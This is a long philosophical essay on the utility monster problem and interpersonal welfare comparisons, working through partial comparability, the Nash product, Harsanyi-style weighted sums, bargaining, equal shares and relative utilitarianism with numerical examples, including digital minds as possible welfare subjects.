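Olga prefers being an academic to being a banker, and Neil prefers the reverse, so on a preference theory each is better off in the career they prefer. Both would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. If a unanimous preference settles which life is better, the ranking is circular, because Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

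A theorist could break the circle by letting other people's preferences override Neil's preferences about his own life. But preference theorists hold that Neil's life goes better to the extent that it satisfies his own preferences, so they would have to abandon their theory to do this.

Defenders of the theory could add that rational, well-informed people never prefer a worse life to a better one. If Olga and Neil are both rational and well informed but still disagree about whether Olga's academic life is better than Neil's life as a banker, then neither life can be better, and the two are incomparable. In a population the size of a country, somebody will probably disagree about almost any pair of lives. If just one rational person thought education made a life worse, more education could not make one person better off than another whose life was otherwise the same. Applied to gambles, this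 approach would remove the monster's claim as soon as one rational person ranked the two cake gambles differently from everyone else. But it would also remove most ordinary comparisons, so ethics would lose nearly as much as if welfare could not be compared at all.

The remaining option is to say that rational, well-informed people always agree about which lives are better, so Olga or Neil must be irrational. The theory then becomes circular, because preferences are rational only if they match the facts about which lives are better, and those facts depend on what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while also saying that being rational includes believing mathematical truths.

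Some of these results depend on how much people would still disagree if they were fully informed and had thought carefully, which nobody knows. In their paper on aggregation, Greaves and Lederman also recommend rules for combining preferences that do not rank each pair of lives in isolation. These rules might produce more comparisons than requiring unanimity would, but Greaves and Lederman think other objections are fatal to the extended preferences programme.

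Sevilla objects to Harsanyi's assumption that people can sympathise perfectly with one another. If sympathising perfectly with John only means ranking the outcomes for him as he would, it does not show how he feels about them. If it means feeling what he feels, Harsanyi has assumed that people can know other minds, which Robbins and Jevons doubted.

### Must a theory of welfare allow comparisons?

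Greaves and Lederman hold that if a preference theory cannot recover welfare comparisons between people, "it is false, since there obviously are some". Broome says much the same about ordinalism, the doctrine that people can learn about welfare only from preferences. He has no doubt that comparisons are possible, and says "so much the worse for ordinalism" if they don't fit it.

Their inference is valid, so someone who accepts a theory without comparisons has to deny that Victoria was better off than the slave. The best case for denying this is that people make such judgements by imagining themselves in both positions and consulting their own preferences. Humans have similar bodies and needs, so they tend to agree, which makes the answer seem obvious even if there is no common scale. This might explain their confidence, but it does not show that they are wrong. People also rely on imagination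 and similarity even to judge that Bob is in pain. The case for denying every comparison rests on general claims about meaning and evidence, which are easier to doubt than the judgement about Victoria.

A preference theorist could accept the inference and look for another source of comparisons. Greaves and Lederman suggest comparing the positions of outcomes in each person's ranking, an approach related to the zero-one rule, or treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact that is comparable between people. In *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, Barrett (2019) argues that the conceptual problem affects theories based on preferences but not those based on desires, and that people can make at least a limited range of objective comparisons of desire satisfaction. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Barrett (2022) discusses Van der Deijl and Brouwer's objection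 that no desire theory plausibly explains how well off someone is when they gain or lose desires. A desire theory could also restore the monster's claim, since the monster might have much stronger desires than anyone else.

Sevilla describes another method proposed by Broome, which does not use preferences. If some set of features determines how good any life is, two lives with the same features are equally good, whoever lives them. Two such matches are enough to connect one being's scale to another's. For example, suppose one pair of matching lives scores 20 for the monster and 0 for a human, and a better pair scores 40 and 10. A rise of 20 monster units then equals a rise of 10 human units, so the exchange rate is 0.5 human units per monster unit. Sevilla accepts this method but adds that the features must include how each being feels about its life, so an observer still has to know something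 about both minds. The method also needs matching lives, which may be hard to find for a being very unlike a human, as some digital minds might be.

So someone can be certain that Victoria was better off than the slave without thinking that every two beings are comparable. Broome is sure that some lives are objectively better than others, but he doubts that anyone can objectively rank every pair. In Amartya Sen's example, Nero's pleasure in burning Rome surely did not outweigh the other Romans' losses, which suggests that even a very rough exchange rate between people's welfare could settle the obvious cases.

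## Can partial comparisons block the monster and keep everyday judgements?

Economists had usually assumed either that people's welfare is fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall did, or that it is not comparable at all, as Robbins did. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that people often make welfare comparisons that Robbins's view rules out but that don't require the exactness of Marshall's. He developed a continuum of assumptions between the two.

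Under partial comparability, the facts determine the exchange rate between two beings' welfare only to within a range. A utilitarian might hope that the range for Bob and Jeff is narrow enough to establish that Bob has more at stake, while the range for a human and the monster is too wide to establish which of them does.

### Rankings on which every rate agrees

A utilitarian who can compare welfare exactly gives each being's unit a weight and adds up the weighted gains and losses. Sen's model allows many lists of weights. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it comes out at least as good on every admissible list:

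b₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + bₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] ≥ 0 for every admissible list b₁, …, bₙ.

If the lists disagree about two options, the rule doesn't rank them. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the admissible lists as a convex cone, meaning that any mixture or positive multiple of admissible lists is also admissible. (Doubling everyone's weight doesn't change the ranking.) If there is only one list, apart from its multiples, the rule is ordinary utilitarianism. If every list of positive weights is admissible, the rule is the Pareto principle, because some list will always give one person's loss enough weight to outweigh everyone else's gains.

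Sen (1999) returned to the idea in his Nobel lecture, arguing that people can judge the case of Nero burning Rome without matching everyone's utilities exactly. Suppose, for example, that Nero gains 10 of his units, 100,000 other Romans each lose 10 of theirs, and anyone's weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. The list of weights most favourable to the fire gives Nero 10 and everyone else 0.1. His gain then counts for 100 and their losses for 100,000, so the fire does more harm than good on every list.

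This verdict depends on the upper limit on Nero's weight. If his weight could be more than 10,000, the fire would come out better on some list, and the ranking would not settle whether the fire was worse. So anyone who is sure that it was worse is assuming that Nero was not a utility monster.

The same method can settle the doctor's case. If a severed artery lowers Bob's welfare by 1,000 of his units and a papercut lowers Jeff's by 1 of his, Bob has more at stake as long as one of Bob's units is worth more than a thousandth of one of Jeff's.

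Partial comparability also avoids the problem of dictators, because an observer can stretch the monster's scale only within limits, and the sizes of gains and losses still matter. A ranking can exclude the monster when the humans would lose a great deal and favour it when they would lose almost nothing.

### Pivato's model

Sen's model takes the admissible weights as given. Pivato starts instead from "psychophysical states". Each state combines a mind, including its personality, beliefs, desires and memories, with physical circumstances such as health and wealth. He assumes that these states have an objective but incomplete ordering. If Zara is healthy and safe while Juan is in a concentration camp, Zara's state ranks higher. If their circumstances are about equally good, the ordering may not rank their states at all.

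Pivato imposes two conditions. First, when two states involve the same mind, the ordering must agree with that mind's own ranking. Second, however well or badly off one mind is, any other mind must be at least as well off in some possible physical circumstances, perhaps extreme ones, and at least as badly off in others. He wrote these conditions for human minds. If the second were extended to monsters, it would exclude a being whose life could be better than any possible human life, which is the kind of monster Parfit had in mind. It would not exclude Ponthiere's monster, which gains a great deal from each crumb but need not live well.

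An incomplete ordering of individual states can still support a ranking of societies. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) constructs approximate versions of the egalitarian and utilitarian rankings. He shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which making anyone better off would make someone else worse off.

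The utilitarian case for the monster depends on comparing gains, which are changes of state. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, orders these changes directly. One way to do this is to collect several measures of welfare, any of which might be right, and count one gain as larger than another only if it is larger on every measure. The approximate utilitarian ranking then adds up everyone's gains and losses on each measure, and ranks one change above another only if its total is at least as large on every measure and larger on at least one.

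Pivato proves that, under certain conditions, this ranking consists of the judgements shared by every ranking that respects unanimity, treats individuals impartially and orders changes consistently. But one of the conditions is that every change one being could undergo has an exact equivalent for every other being. Pivato calls this "somewhat restrictive", and a monster capable of larger gains than any human could have would violate it.

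Pivato applies the model to a tax. Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. The tax takes $1,023 from Sue, of which $638 is lost to inefficiency and $385 reaches Juan. Each doubling of a person's money brings one unit of benefit on that person's own scale, and one of Sue's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of Juan's. Juan ends up with $513, slightly more than four times what he had, so he gains slightly more than 2 units. Sue ends up with $1,024, slightly more than half of what she had, so she loses slightly less than 1 unit. Even if her units are worth twice as much as his, he gains more than she loses.

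This kind of argument can restore the case for redistribution that Robbins attacked, provided the rich person is not a utility monster. If one of Sue's units might be worth 1,000 of Juan's, the tax no longer ranks higher.

### One monster and ten humans

Suppose a resource can give the monster one of its own units of welfare or give each of ten humans one of theirs. For simplicity, the humans all share the same unit. If one monster unit is worth r human units, the monster would gain the equivalent of r human units, and the humans would gain 10 in total.

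| Admissible rates (human units per monster unit) | Highest rate divided by lowest | Whose claim is stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Undetermined |
| 0.001 to 5 | 5,000 | The humans' |
| 9 to 11 | About 1.2 | Undetermined |
| 20 to 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 | The monster's |

Every admissible rate favours the monster if the lowest is above 10, and the humans if the highest is below 10. The verdict therefore depends on where the interval lies relative to 10, not on its width. The rates in the first and last rows are equally uncertain, yet the monster has a determinate claim only in the last. The interval from 9 to 11 is very narrow, but there is no verdict because it includes rates on both sides of 10.

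More generally, let the monster gain g of its units and the humans lose l of theirs in total. The monster's gain is determinately larger than the humans' loss if r_min × g > l, where r_min is the lowest admissible rate for converting its units into theirs. The gain is determinately smaller if r_max × g < l, where r_max is the highest admissible rate. So to block the monster's claim, a utilitarian has to keep r_min × g at or below l. Showing that the monster's pleasures are hard to measure is not enough, because they might be hard to measure and still certain to be enormous.

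A large enough gain can also overcome any positive lower bound. If the lowest rate is 0.001 and the humans would lose 10 units, the monster needs to gain more than 10,000. It could gain that much from a benefit that lasts long enough, without feeling anything more intense. If the resource is a machine that gives the monster one unit a day, the monster's total gain will pass 10,000 in less than 28 years, assuming that welfare adds up over time and that the humans would have benefited only once.

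Rescaling the monster's utility no longer helps. Dividing its numbers by 100 would turn a gain of 10,001 into 100.01, but each new unit would be a hundred times as large, so the lowest rate would rise from 0.001 to 0.1 human units per monster unit. The gain would still be worth at least 10.001 human units.

Large numbers of humans can outweigh the monster's gain, as in Nero's case. If the highest rate is 1,000, the humans' combined loss is determinately greater when more than 1,000 of them would each lose a unit so that the monster could gain one. But Nero's fire harmed everyone at once, whereas the monster can take crumbs from one person at a time. Suppose each crumb taken lowers a human's welfare by 1 unit and raises the monster's by more than 1,000. Then every transfer is an improvement even at a rate of 0.001, and the monster gets all the crumbs however many humans there are.

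If every rate above zero were admissible up to some maximum, the monster's gains could never be large enough to outweigh a human loss at all of those rates. But this assumption would be hard to accept if the monster could also suffer. Suppose a human could end the monster's agony by accepting a papercut. At some admissible rates the papercut would matter more, so the ranking would not favour ending the agony, however intense or prolonged it was.

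A utilitarian could try setting different limits for different parts of the monster's life. Its agony might have to count for something because humans know what agony is like, while ecstasies that no human has felt might count for almost nothing. Weights can also vary between choices. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, presents a procedure that gives people a larger say in a decision the more strongly they feel about it, relative to some norm. This procedure would favour a monster that felt strongly about every slice of cake, unless the norm was the monster's own usual strength of feeling. If unfamiliarity is the reason for discounting the monster's ecstasies, it is equally a reason for discounting any agony worse than humans can feel.

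### Acting when the rates disagree

The gaps in Pivato's ordering might reflect human ignorance, or there might be no fact to know. List calls the first kind of comparison underdetermined and the second indeterminate. Pivato illustrates the difference with two distant events. In classical physics, one may have happened first even if nobody can measure which. In special relativity, there is no fact about which came first if light could not have travelled between them. Pivato notes that Sen makes a similar distinction between "tentative" and "assertive" incompleteness.

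If the gaps in our comparisons reflect ignorance, the defence against the monster is temporary. Research that raised the lowest plausible rate from 0.001 to 11 would establish the monster's claim to the resource. Someone who assigned probabilities to the rates might favour the monster even before then. If there is no fact about the rate, research can't fill the gaps, but someone still has to decide who gets the resource.

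If a utilitarian may choose any option that is not ranked worse than another, she may give the resource to the monster when the ranking doesn't compare the two options, just as she could under the Pareto principle. This rule also causes a problem when choices come one after another. Suppose the exchange rate is between 0.001 and 1,000, and an official takes the resource from the ten humans and gives it to the monster. The rule permits this. She then gives it back, but a tenth of it is lost in the transfer, so each human now has 0.9 units instead of 1. The rule permits this too, since 9 human units may be worth more or less than 1 monster unit. But the humans are now worse off than at the start and the monster is no better off, so the official has made things worse at every admissible rate.

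She could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse, at every rate, than one she has already passed up. But once she had given the resource to the monster, the same rule would stop her from returning it to the humans at a loss, so the monster would keep the resource because it had received it first.

The official could instead split the resource equally between the monster and the humans. If half the resource brings each side half the benefit, the monster gains 0.5 units and the humans 5 in total. No other division is better at every rate, so the ranking permits an equal split, but it does not favour one. Splitting produces less welfare than giving everything to the monster when the rate is above 10, and less than giving everything to the humans when it is below 10. The official would need some other reason to split the resource, such as fairness.

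### Can the intervals be narrow only among humans?

The defence would be ad hoc if utilitarians widened an interval whenever they disliked the verdict. One of Pivato's examples suggests a more principled rule, under which comparisons become less precise as minds become less alike. All beings share a zero, which might be the value of permanent unconsciousness, but their units of welfare may differ. If the psychological distance between two beings is d, the exchange rate between their units lies between c⁻ᵈ and cᵈ, where c is a constant greater than 1.

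Let c be 2. Two people at a distance of 1 then have an exchange rate between ½ and 2, which is precise enough to judge the tax on Sue. A monster at a distance of 10 from every human has a rate between 1/1,024 and 1,024, so the ranking doesn't settle whether it or the ten humans should get the resource. A dog at a distance of 6 has a rate between 1/64 and 64. If the injury to Rob, the dog Fischer and Sebo describe, lowers his welfare by 1,000 of his units and the papercut lowers Jeff's by 1 of his, Rob loses more even at the lowest rate. The same rule therefore keeps several everyday judgements and blocks the monster's claim to the resource.

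Pivato argues that similar minds are comparable on the grounds that people already compare their past and future selves. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now. People also save money, choose an education or enter therapy because they expect their future selves to benefit. Those selves can have different desires and personalities, so Pivato treats these judgements as comparisons between different minds. They don't establish whether chains of small changes could connect a human mind to a very different one.

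The rule requires a way to measure psychological distance. Jevons's hypothetical monster differs from an ordinary person only in how strongly it feels. If distance depends only on choices and physiology, the distance between the two is 0 and they must have the same unit, which assumes that there is no such monster. If distance also depends on how intensely they feel, nobody can measure it without first comparing their feelings.

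Wider intervals could also disadvantage people with unusual minds. Suppose a dose of medicine would give one patient 5 of her units or another patient 1 of his. If the distance between them is 1, her gain is worth at least 2.5 of his units, so she has the stronger claim. If her mind is unusual enough to put her at a distance of 3, her gain might be worth only 0.625 of his units, so neither claim ranks above the other.

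Pivato also suggests a way to set limits without measuring distance. Each member of a jury compares every pair of psychophysical states, and a comparison counts only if all the jurors agree. (A two-thirds majority rule could produce a circular ranking.) Jurors might agree closely about other humans but disagree widely about monsters. However, a single juror who thought a monster's pleasures counted for almost nothing could lower the bound almost to zero, and a juror who thought the same of depressed people's pleasures could lower the bound for them just as far.

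A definition of comparability might also exclude some beings. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives comparable units from a definition of comparable utilities instead of assuming that such units exist. Not every profile (a list of one utility function for each individual) meets that definition. This would help against the monster only if profiles of humans met the definition and profiles that included the monster did not.

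None of these approaches guarantees that every monster will be hard to compare with humans. If designers copied a human brain and left out only its boredom and tolerance, the result might be at a distance of only 1 from an ordinary person, with an exchange rate between ½ and 2. Suppose it would gain one unit from each of thirty slices of cake, while ten humans would gain 10 units in total from the same cake before they tired of it. The monster's 30 units would be worth at least 15 human units, so its claim to the cake would be determinate.

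## Can conflicts be settled without comparing welfare?

Even rough comparisons of welfare can favour the monster if its gains are large enough. Some rules for dividing resources require no comparison of one being's gain with another's loss, yet can still be used to choose between divisions that the Pareto principle leaves unranked. None of these rules is designed to maximise total welfare, so a utilitarian who adopted one would give up the first step of Nozick's argument.

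### Multiplying gains

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the beings' gains instead of adding them. Each being has a baseline, dᵢ, such as its welfare if it gets no cake. The best outcome is the one with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Suppose a human and a monster share a cake. The human gets a share x, worth 10x in her units, and the monster gets the rest, worth 1,000(1 − x) in its own. Both have a baseline of 0. Adding the two numbers gives the highest total when x = 0, so the monster gets everything. The product is

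10x × 1,000(1 − x) = 10,000x(1 − x),

which is largest when x = ½. Dividing the monster's utilities by 100 turns the 10,000 into 100, but an equal split is still best. Stretching one being's scale multiplies the product by the same number for every division, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a being's utilities also raises its baseline by that constant, which cancels.

With n humans whose utilities are proportional to their shares, the product of everyone's utilities is largest when everyone gets the same amount, so the monster gets 1/(n + 1) of the cake. If there are ten humans, it gets one eleventh, however much it enjoys cake.

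If the resource is indivisible, either the monster or the humans gain nothing, so the product of their gains is 0 whoever gets it. A lottery breaks this tie. If the monster wins with probability p, its expected gain is 1,000p and each of the ten humans' is 10(1 − p). The product of these expected gains is largest when p is 1/11.

The monster does better if the humans tire of cake and it doesn't. If each human's utility is proportional to the square root of her share, the monster gets one sixth of the cake. If it is proportional to the hundredth root, the monster gets about 91%, but each human's crumb still brings her about 95% of the welfare that the whole cake would. More generally, if no being's gains accelerate as its share grows, each of the eleven gets at least one eleventh of the welfare it could have had from the whole cake. (If one had less, moving 1% of the way towards giving it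 everything would cost the others at most 1% of their gains each. That would lower the product by about 10%, but the one being's gain would rise by more than 10%.)

The Nash product does need cardinal utilities. If only the order of the human's outcomes has meaning, an observer may square her utilities, which gives her two thirds of the cake. Preferences over gambles do not fully solve this problem. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, gives an example in which four outcomes have utilities of 1, 3, 4 and 5. The step from 1 to 3 is larger than the step from 4 to 5. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 9, 16 and 25, which keeps the order but makes the first step smaller than the last. To prefer the original numbers as a measure of welfare, a theorist has to assume that one gamble is better for someone than another exactly when it offers her more expected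 welfare.

### Why multiply?

The formula may look arbitrary, but the equal split between the human and the monster also follows from three conditions that do not mention products:

- The division wastes nothing.
- If two beings are in exactly similar positions, they get the same.
- Stretching one being's scale makes no difference.

If we divide each being's utilities by the utility it would get from the whole cake, both scales run from 0 to 1 in proportion to the being's share. The two are then in similar positions, so each must get half. Since stretching a scale does not change the right division, half each is also right on the original scales. To cover cases where each extra piece of cake adds less utility, Nash added the condition that removing an option nobody would have chosen does not change the choice.

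In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) defend the Nash product as a way to rank outcomes for a whole society. They assume an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for everybody. They then list several criteria that a reasonable ranking should meet and prove that the Nash product meets them.

Someone who thinks the monster really does gain more than the human will reject the condition about stretching, because it discards that fact. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), a paper on bargaining theory, likewise identifies scale invariance as the problem when a welfare function comes from outside the bargaining. Anyone who denies that there is a fact about who gains more has no such reason to reject the condition.

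### Choosing a baseline

If a doctor can treat either Bob's severed artery or Jeff's papercut, and the baseline is no treatment, maximising the Nash product wrongly implies that she should toss a coin, because the product ignores the size of each man's gain.

Death is a more promising baseline. Suppose Bob is 1 of his units above death if untreated and 100 if treated, while Jeff is 999 of his units above death if untreated and 1,000 if treated. Treating Bob gives a product of 100 × 999 = 99,900, and treating Jeff gives 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. Stretching either man's scale doesn't change which product is larger. The rule therefore supports the ordinary judgement that the doctor should treat Bob, which the Pareto principle could not do.

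However, the same baseline can restore the monster's claim. Suppose that without the cake the monster and the ten humans would each be 1,000 of their own units above death. The takeover raises the monster to 2,000, which doubles the product. Exclusion raises each human to 1,010, which increases the product by only about 10%. The rule favours the takeover because it now responds to proportional gains, and the monster's welfare doubles while each human's would have risen by 1%. This result is still milder than Nozick's, because the product is 0 if anyone is at the baseline. The monster could therefore take the humans' luxuries but could not kill them.

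Each being therefore needs a meaningful baseline, and preferences over gambles do not supply one. On List's classification, a common baseline such as death already allows one kind of comparison between beings. What would count as death is also unclear for some digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that someone could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy, and they leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same one.

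The product also gives odd results when welfare falls below the baseline. If the human loses 10 and the monster loses 1,000, the product is 10,000, the same as if they had gained those amounts. If only one being is below its baseline, the product is negative, and benefiting anyone else lowers it. Nakamura and Kaneko's origin avoids this because it is one of the worst outcomes for everyone, so nobody can fall below it. But such a low baseline puts beings that can suffer terribly at a disadvantage. If a human's worst outcome is 100,000 of her units below her ordinary life, a gain of 10 units from cake hardly changes her distance from it. A monster that cannot suffer might have no welfare without cake, so even a small slice would make a large proportional difference to it.

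The Nash product also cannot show whether to create a monster in the first place. Each new being multiplies the product by a factor that might be 1,000 on one scale and 0.1 on another. Once new beings exist, they reduce everyone else's share. If a digital monster made 89 copies of itself and each copy counted separately, the 90 monsters would get 90% of the cake, and each of the ten humans would get 1% instead of 9%.

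### Weights that carry units

Nebel defends a rule that adds gains without comparing them. It is based on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that expected utilities can represent both what is better for each being and what is better overall. Suppose also that whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking then maximises a weighted sum,

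W = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ,

in which every weight k is positive.

Harsanyi thought this result supported a utilitarian ethic even without interpersonal comparisons. The usual objection is that stretching the monster's utility scale without adjusting the weights can change the ranking, so the sum must depend on comparing the monster's units with everyone else's.

Nebel replies that the weights have units, like a price per kilogram, and are not plain numbers. Suppose a seller charges $10 per kilogram plus $500 per cubic metre for a car. A car of 1,500 kilograms and 10 cubic metres then costs $20,000. The seller adds two amounts of money without asking whether a kilogram is more than a cubic metre. If she weighs cars in grams instead, she charges one cent per gram and the total stays the same. In the same way, dividing the monster's utilities by 100 multiplies its weight by 100, so the ranking does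 not change.

Nebel picks a fixed difference in welfare for each being and divides that being's gains and losses by it. The results are numbers without units, so it makes sense to add them. Nebel denies that this puts everyone's welfare on a common scale, because it measures each being's gains and losses only against another difference in that being's own welfare.

Whether the takeover or exclusion is better depends on which differences we pick. Suppose each human's difference is 1 human unit. If the monster's is 100 of its units, the takeover scores 1,000/100 = 10 and exclusion scores 10 × 10 = 100, so exclusion is better. If the monster's is 1 of its units, the takeover scores 1,000 and exclusion still scores 100, so the takeover is better. A utilitarian would like to give everyone equal weight, but Nebel argues that without interpersonal comparisons, calling two beings' weights equal is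 as meaningless as asking whether the gravitational constant equals the speed of light.

Harsanyi first said that the weights would have to rest on personal value judgements. He later argued that nobody can choose them rationally without converting everyone's utilities to the same unit, which would bring back interpersonal comparisons. Nebel disagrees and suggests choosing differences that seem, on reflection, equally important morally, without claiming that they are equal in size.

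For example, someone might judge that sparing the monster a day of torment is exactly as important as sparing a human one. This judgement settles every other conflict between them, because each being's own preferences show how it weighs torment against cake. Suppose a day of torment lowers a human's utility by 20 of her units and the monster's by 2,000 of its own. The takeover scores 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 and exclusion scores 10 × 10/20 = 5, so the humans should have the cake. But if a day of torment lowers the monster's utility by only 50 of its units, the takeover scores 20 and the monster should have it. This monster would endure up to twenty days of torment for the cake, while each human would endure at most half a day for her share. So the monster can regain its claim even though nobody has compared its welfare with a human's.

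A utilitarian could prevent this by starting from a different judgement, for example that a feast for the monster is no more important than a meal for a human. But they would then be assuming most of what the defence was supposed to show.

Other proposals take the weights from facts about each being. David Gauthier divided each person's gain by the largest gain they could have made, a method that resembles relative utilitarianism. Nebel notes that this largest gain changes when a better option appears, so it is not a constant. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) base the weights on just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect.

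Nebel himself believes that welfare can be compared between people. He claims that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises but denies such comparisons should adopt this rule. He regards it as a verbal question whether to call the rule utilitarian, since it does not rank outcomes by total welfare.

### Bargaining

Contractarians hold that a fair division is one that self-interested parties would agree to, so each party's baseline is what it would get without an agreement. If utilities are proportional to shares, maximising the Nash product gives each of two parties its baseline plus half of what remains, however much either enjoys the cake. A monster that could seize 90% of the cake, with the rest lost in the fight, would get 95%. A helpless monster facing a human who could do the same would get 5%.

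Shulman and Bostrom consider bargaining because methods that weigh every agent's preferences equally may give an agent with power and good alternatives no reason to cooperate. Under a bargain, super-beneficiaries would get no more than their bargaining power could win them. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Bargaining protects others from a utility monster only while the monster is weak, and a powerful machine that felt nothing could also claim most of the resources.

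They also object that bargaining gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power. A donor choosing between children at risk of malaria and digital minds in distress learns nothing useful from how well either group could fight for the money. The formula does give a helpless party half of what remains, but it does so by assuming that the others need that party's agreement, and a farmer doesn't need a hen's agreement.

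A contractarian could require the human and the monster to bargain as equals, with the same baseline share. Each would then get half, but only because of a prior moral judgement that they should bargain as equals. If they instead had to choose without knowing which of them they would be, they would face Harsanyi's gambles between being the monster and being a human, and would need the extended preferences that people seem not to share.

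In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the bargaining theorist Binmore (2009) agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little or no content if nobody could sensibly compare different people's utilities.

### Equal shares of resources

A simpler rule divides resources equally and requires no facts about welfare, not even a baseline. If ten humans share the cake with the monster, the monster gets one eleventh, the same as under the Nash product when utilities are proportional to shares.

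If there are several goods, giving everyone an identical bundle may be wasteful, since the monster might want electricity and the humans cake. Economists consider instead giving everyone the same income and letting them trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody then prefers another's bundle to their own, because they could have bought it. This test uses only each being's own preferences. Murakami and Nagahisa (2025) show in *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare* that two conditions based on leximin (a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst off) also single out this rule. Someone who does compare welfare between people could therefore reach it too.

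Equal shares can be disastrous for beings with great needs. Suppose ten people each need 5% of the food to survive, and an eleventh, who is ill, needs 20%. There is enough for everyone, since they need only 70% in total. But equal shares give each person about 9%, so the eleventh dies.

The Nash product would save her if we measured gains from bare survival. Assuming that welfare above that point is proportional to extra food, everyone would get what they need to survive plus an equal part of the remaining 30%. But a monster can also have great needs. If it needed 45% of the food to survive, the same method would give it about 45.5% and leave each human with about 5.5%, barely more than they need to survive. Equal shares would leave the humans comfortable, but the monster would starve.

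Humans could become the beings with great needs. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. Suppose a digital mind needs 1 unit a month and 2,400 units are available. Ten humans sharing the energy equally would each get 240 units, twice what they need. If a thousand digital minds joined them, there would still be enough to meet everyone's needs, but an equal share would be about 2.4 units, so all the humans would die while the digital minds had more than they needed.

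Shulman and Bostrom point out that people could copy digital minds very quickly, so the number of digital minds might grow rapidly. A society could give shares only to beings that already exist, but then human children born later would get nothing either.

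## What happens to the monster when everyone's welfare is scaled to one range?

The zero-one rule restricts the monster by giving every being a welfare scale of the same length, not by dividing resources equally, as equal shares do. Relative utilitarianism then adds up the scaled numbers, so it can rank the takeover against exclusion, which a utilitarian who denies interpersonal comparisons cannot do.

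### Scoring the options

The scaled utility of outcome x for being i is

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ),

where min uᵢ and max uᵢ are the being's utilities in its worst and best outcomes. (A being that is indifferent between all the outcomes gets 0 for each.) Multiplying a being's utilities by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, and adding a constant changes neither, so the arbitrary unit and zero drop out.

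*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) defines scaled utility as a probability. If the monster likes a snack exactly as much as a 0.3 chance of a feast, its best outcome, the snack has a scaled utility of 0.3.

Suppose a monster and ten humans face a takeover (A), a compromise (B) and exclusion of the monster (C).

| Option | Monster | Each human | Raw sum | Monster, scaled | Each human, scaled | Scaled sum |
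|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 400 | 8 | 480 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Scaling reverses the ranking. Each monster unit then counts as 0.01 human units, because the humans' range is 10 and the monster's is 1,000. If the monster enjoyed everything a thousand times as much, each of its units would count a thousandth as much, and the scaled sums would not change.

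However, the monster gets nothing in C, and the rule doesn't guarantee it a minimum. With only one human, the scaled sums for A, B and C would be 1, 1.2 and 1, so the compromise, B, would be best. With two humans, B and C tie, and with three or more, C is best. Sprumont's *On relative egalitarianism* (2013) studies a gentler rule, which applies leximin to the scaled numbers. The lowest score is 0 in A, 0.4 in B and 0 in C, so this rule selects B.

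Scaling does not always rule out giving everything to the monster. Suppose the beings are dividing a cake, and each one's utility is proportional to its share. Each being's scaled utility is then its share of the cake, so the scaled sum is 1 for every division that wastes nothing. A relative utilitarian has to say that giving the monster the whole cake is as good as an equal split.

The tie disappears if humans gain less from each extra piece of cake and the monster doesn't. If each human's utility is proportional to the square root of her share, maximizing the Nash product gives the monster one sixth of the cake. Relative utilitarianism gives it none, because even when each of the ten humans has a tenth of the cake, another crumb raises a human's score about 1.6 times as much as it would raise the monster's.

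### What the axioms assume

Several theorists have looked for conditions that only relative utilitarianism meets. They start from Arrow's theorem, in particular his condition that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how each being compares those two.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, criticise Arrow's independence condition with an example from Pearce. In one outcome, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we know only which outcome each child prefers, the first wins by four votes to one. To see what is wrong with letting the fifth child die, we have to compare the extra toy with something else, such as an outcome in which one of the other four dies. If the toy is worth a thousandth of the distance between dying and having 1,001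 toys, letting the fifth child die raises the others' scores by 0.004 in total and lowers the fifth's by 1. Arrow's condition does not allow this comparison. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also objects that the condition makes a ranking insensitive to how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) replace it with a weaker condition about redundant options. An option is redundant if there is one lottery over the other options that every being considers exactly as good. For example, an option that gave the monster 500 and each human 5 would be redundant, because all eleven beings would consider it as good as a coin toss between A and C. B is not redundant, because the monster considers it as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of A and otherwise C, but for each human the chance of A would have to be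 20%.

Dhillon and Mertens's main conditions are roughly these:

- The overall ranking of lotteries is as consistent as each being's own preferences, in the sense that von Neumann and Morgenstern required.
- Exchanging two beings' preferences leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Preferences about redundant options make no difference to how the other options rank.
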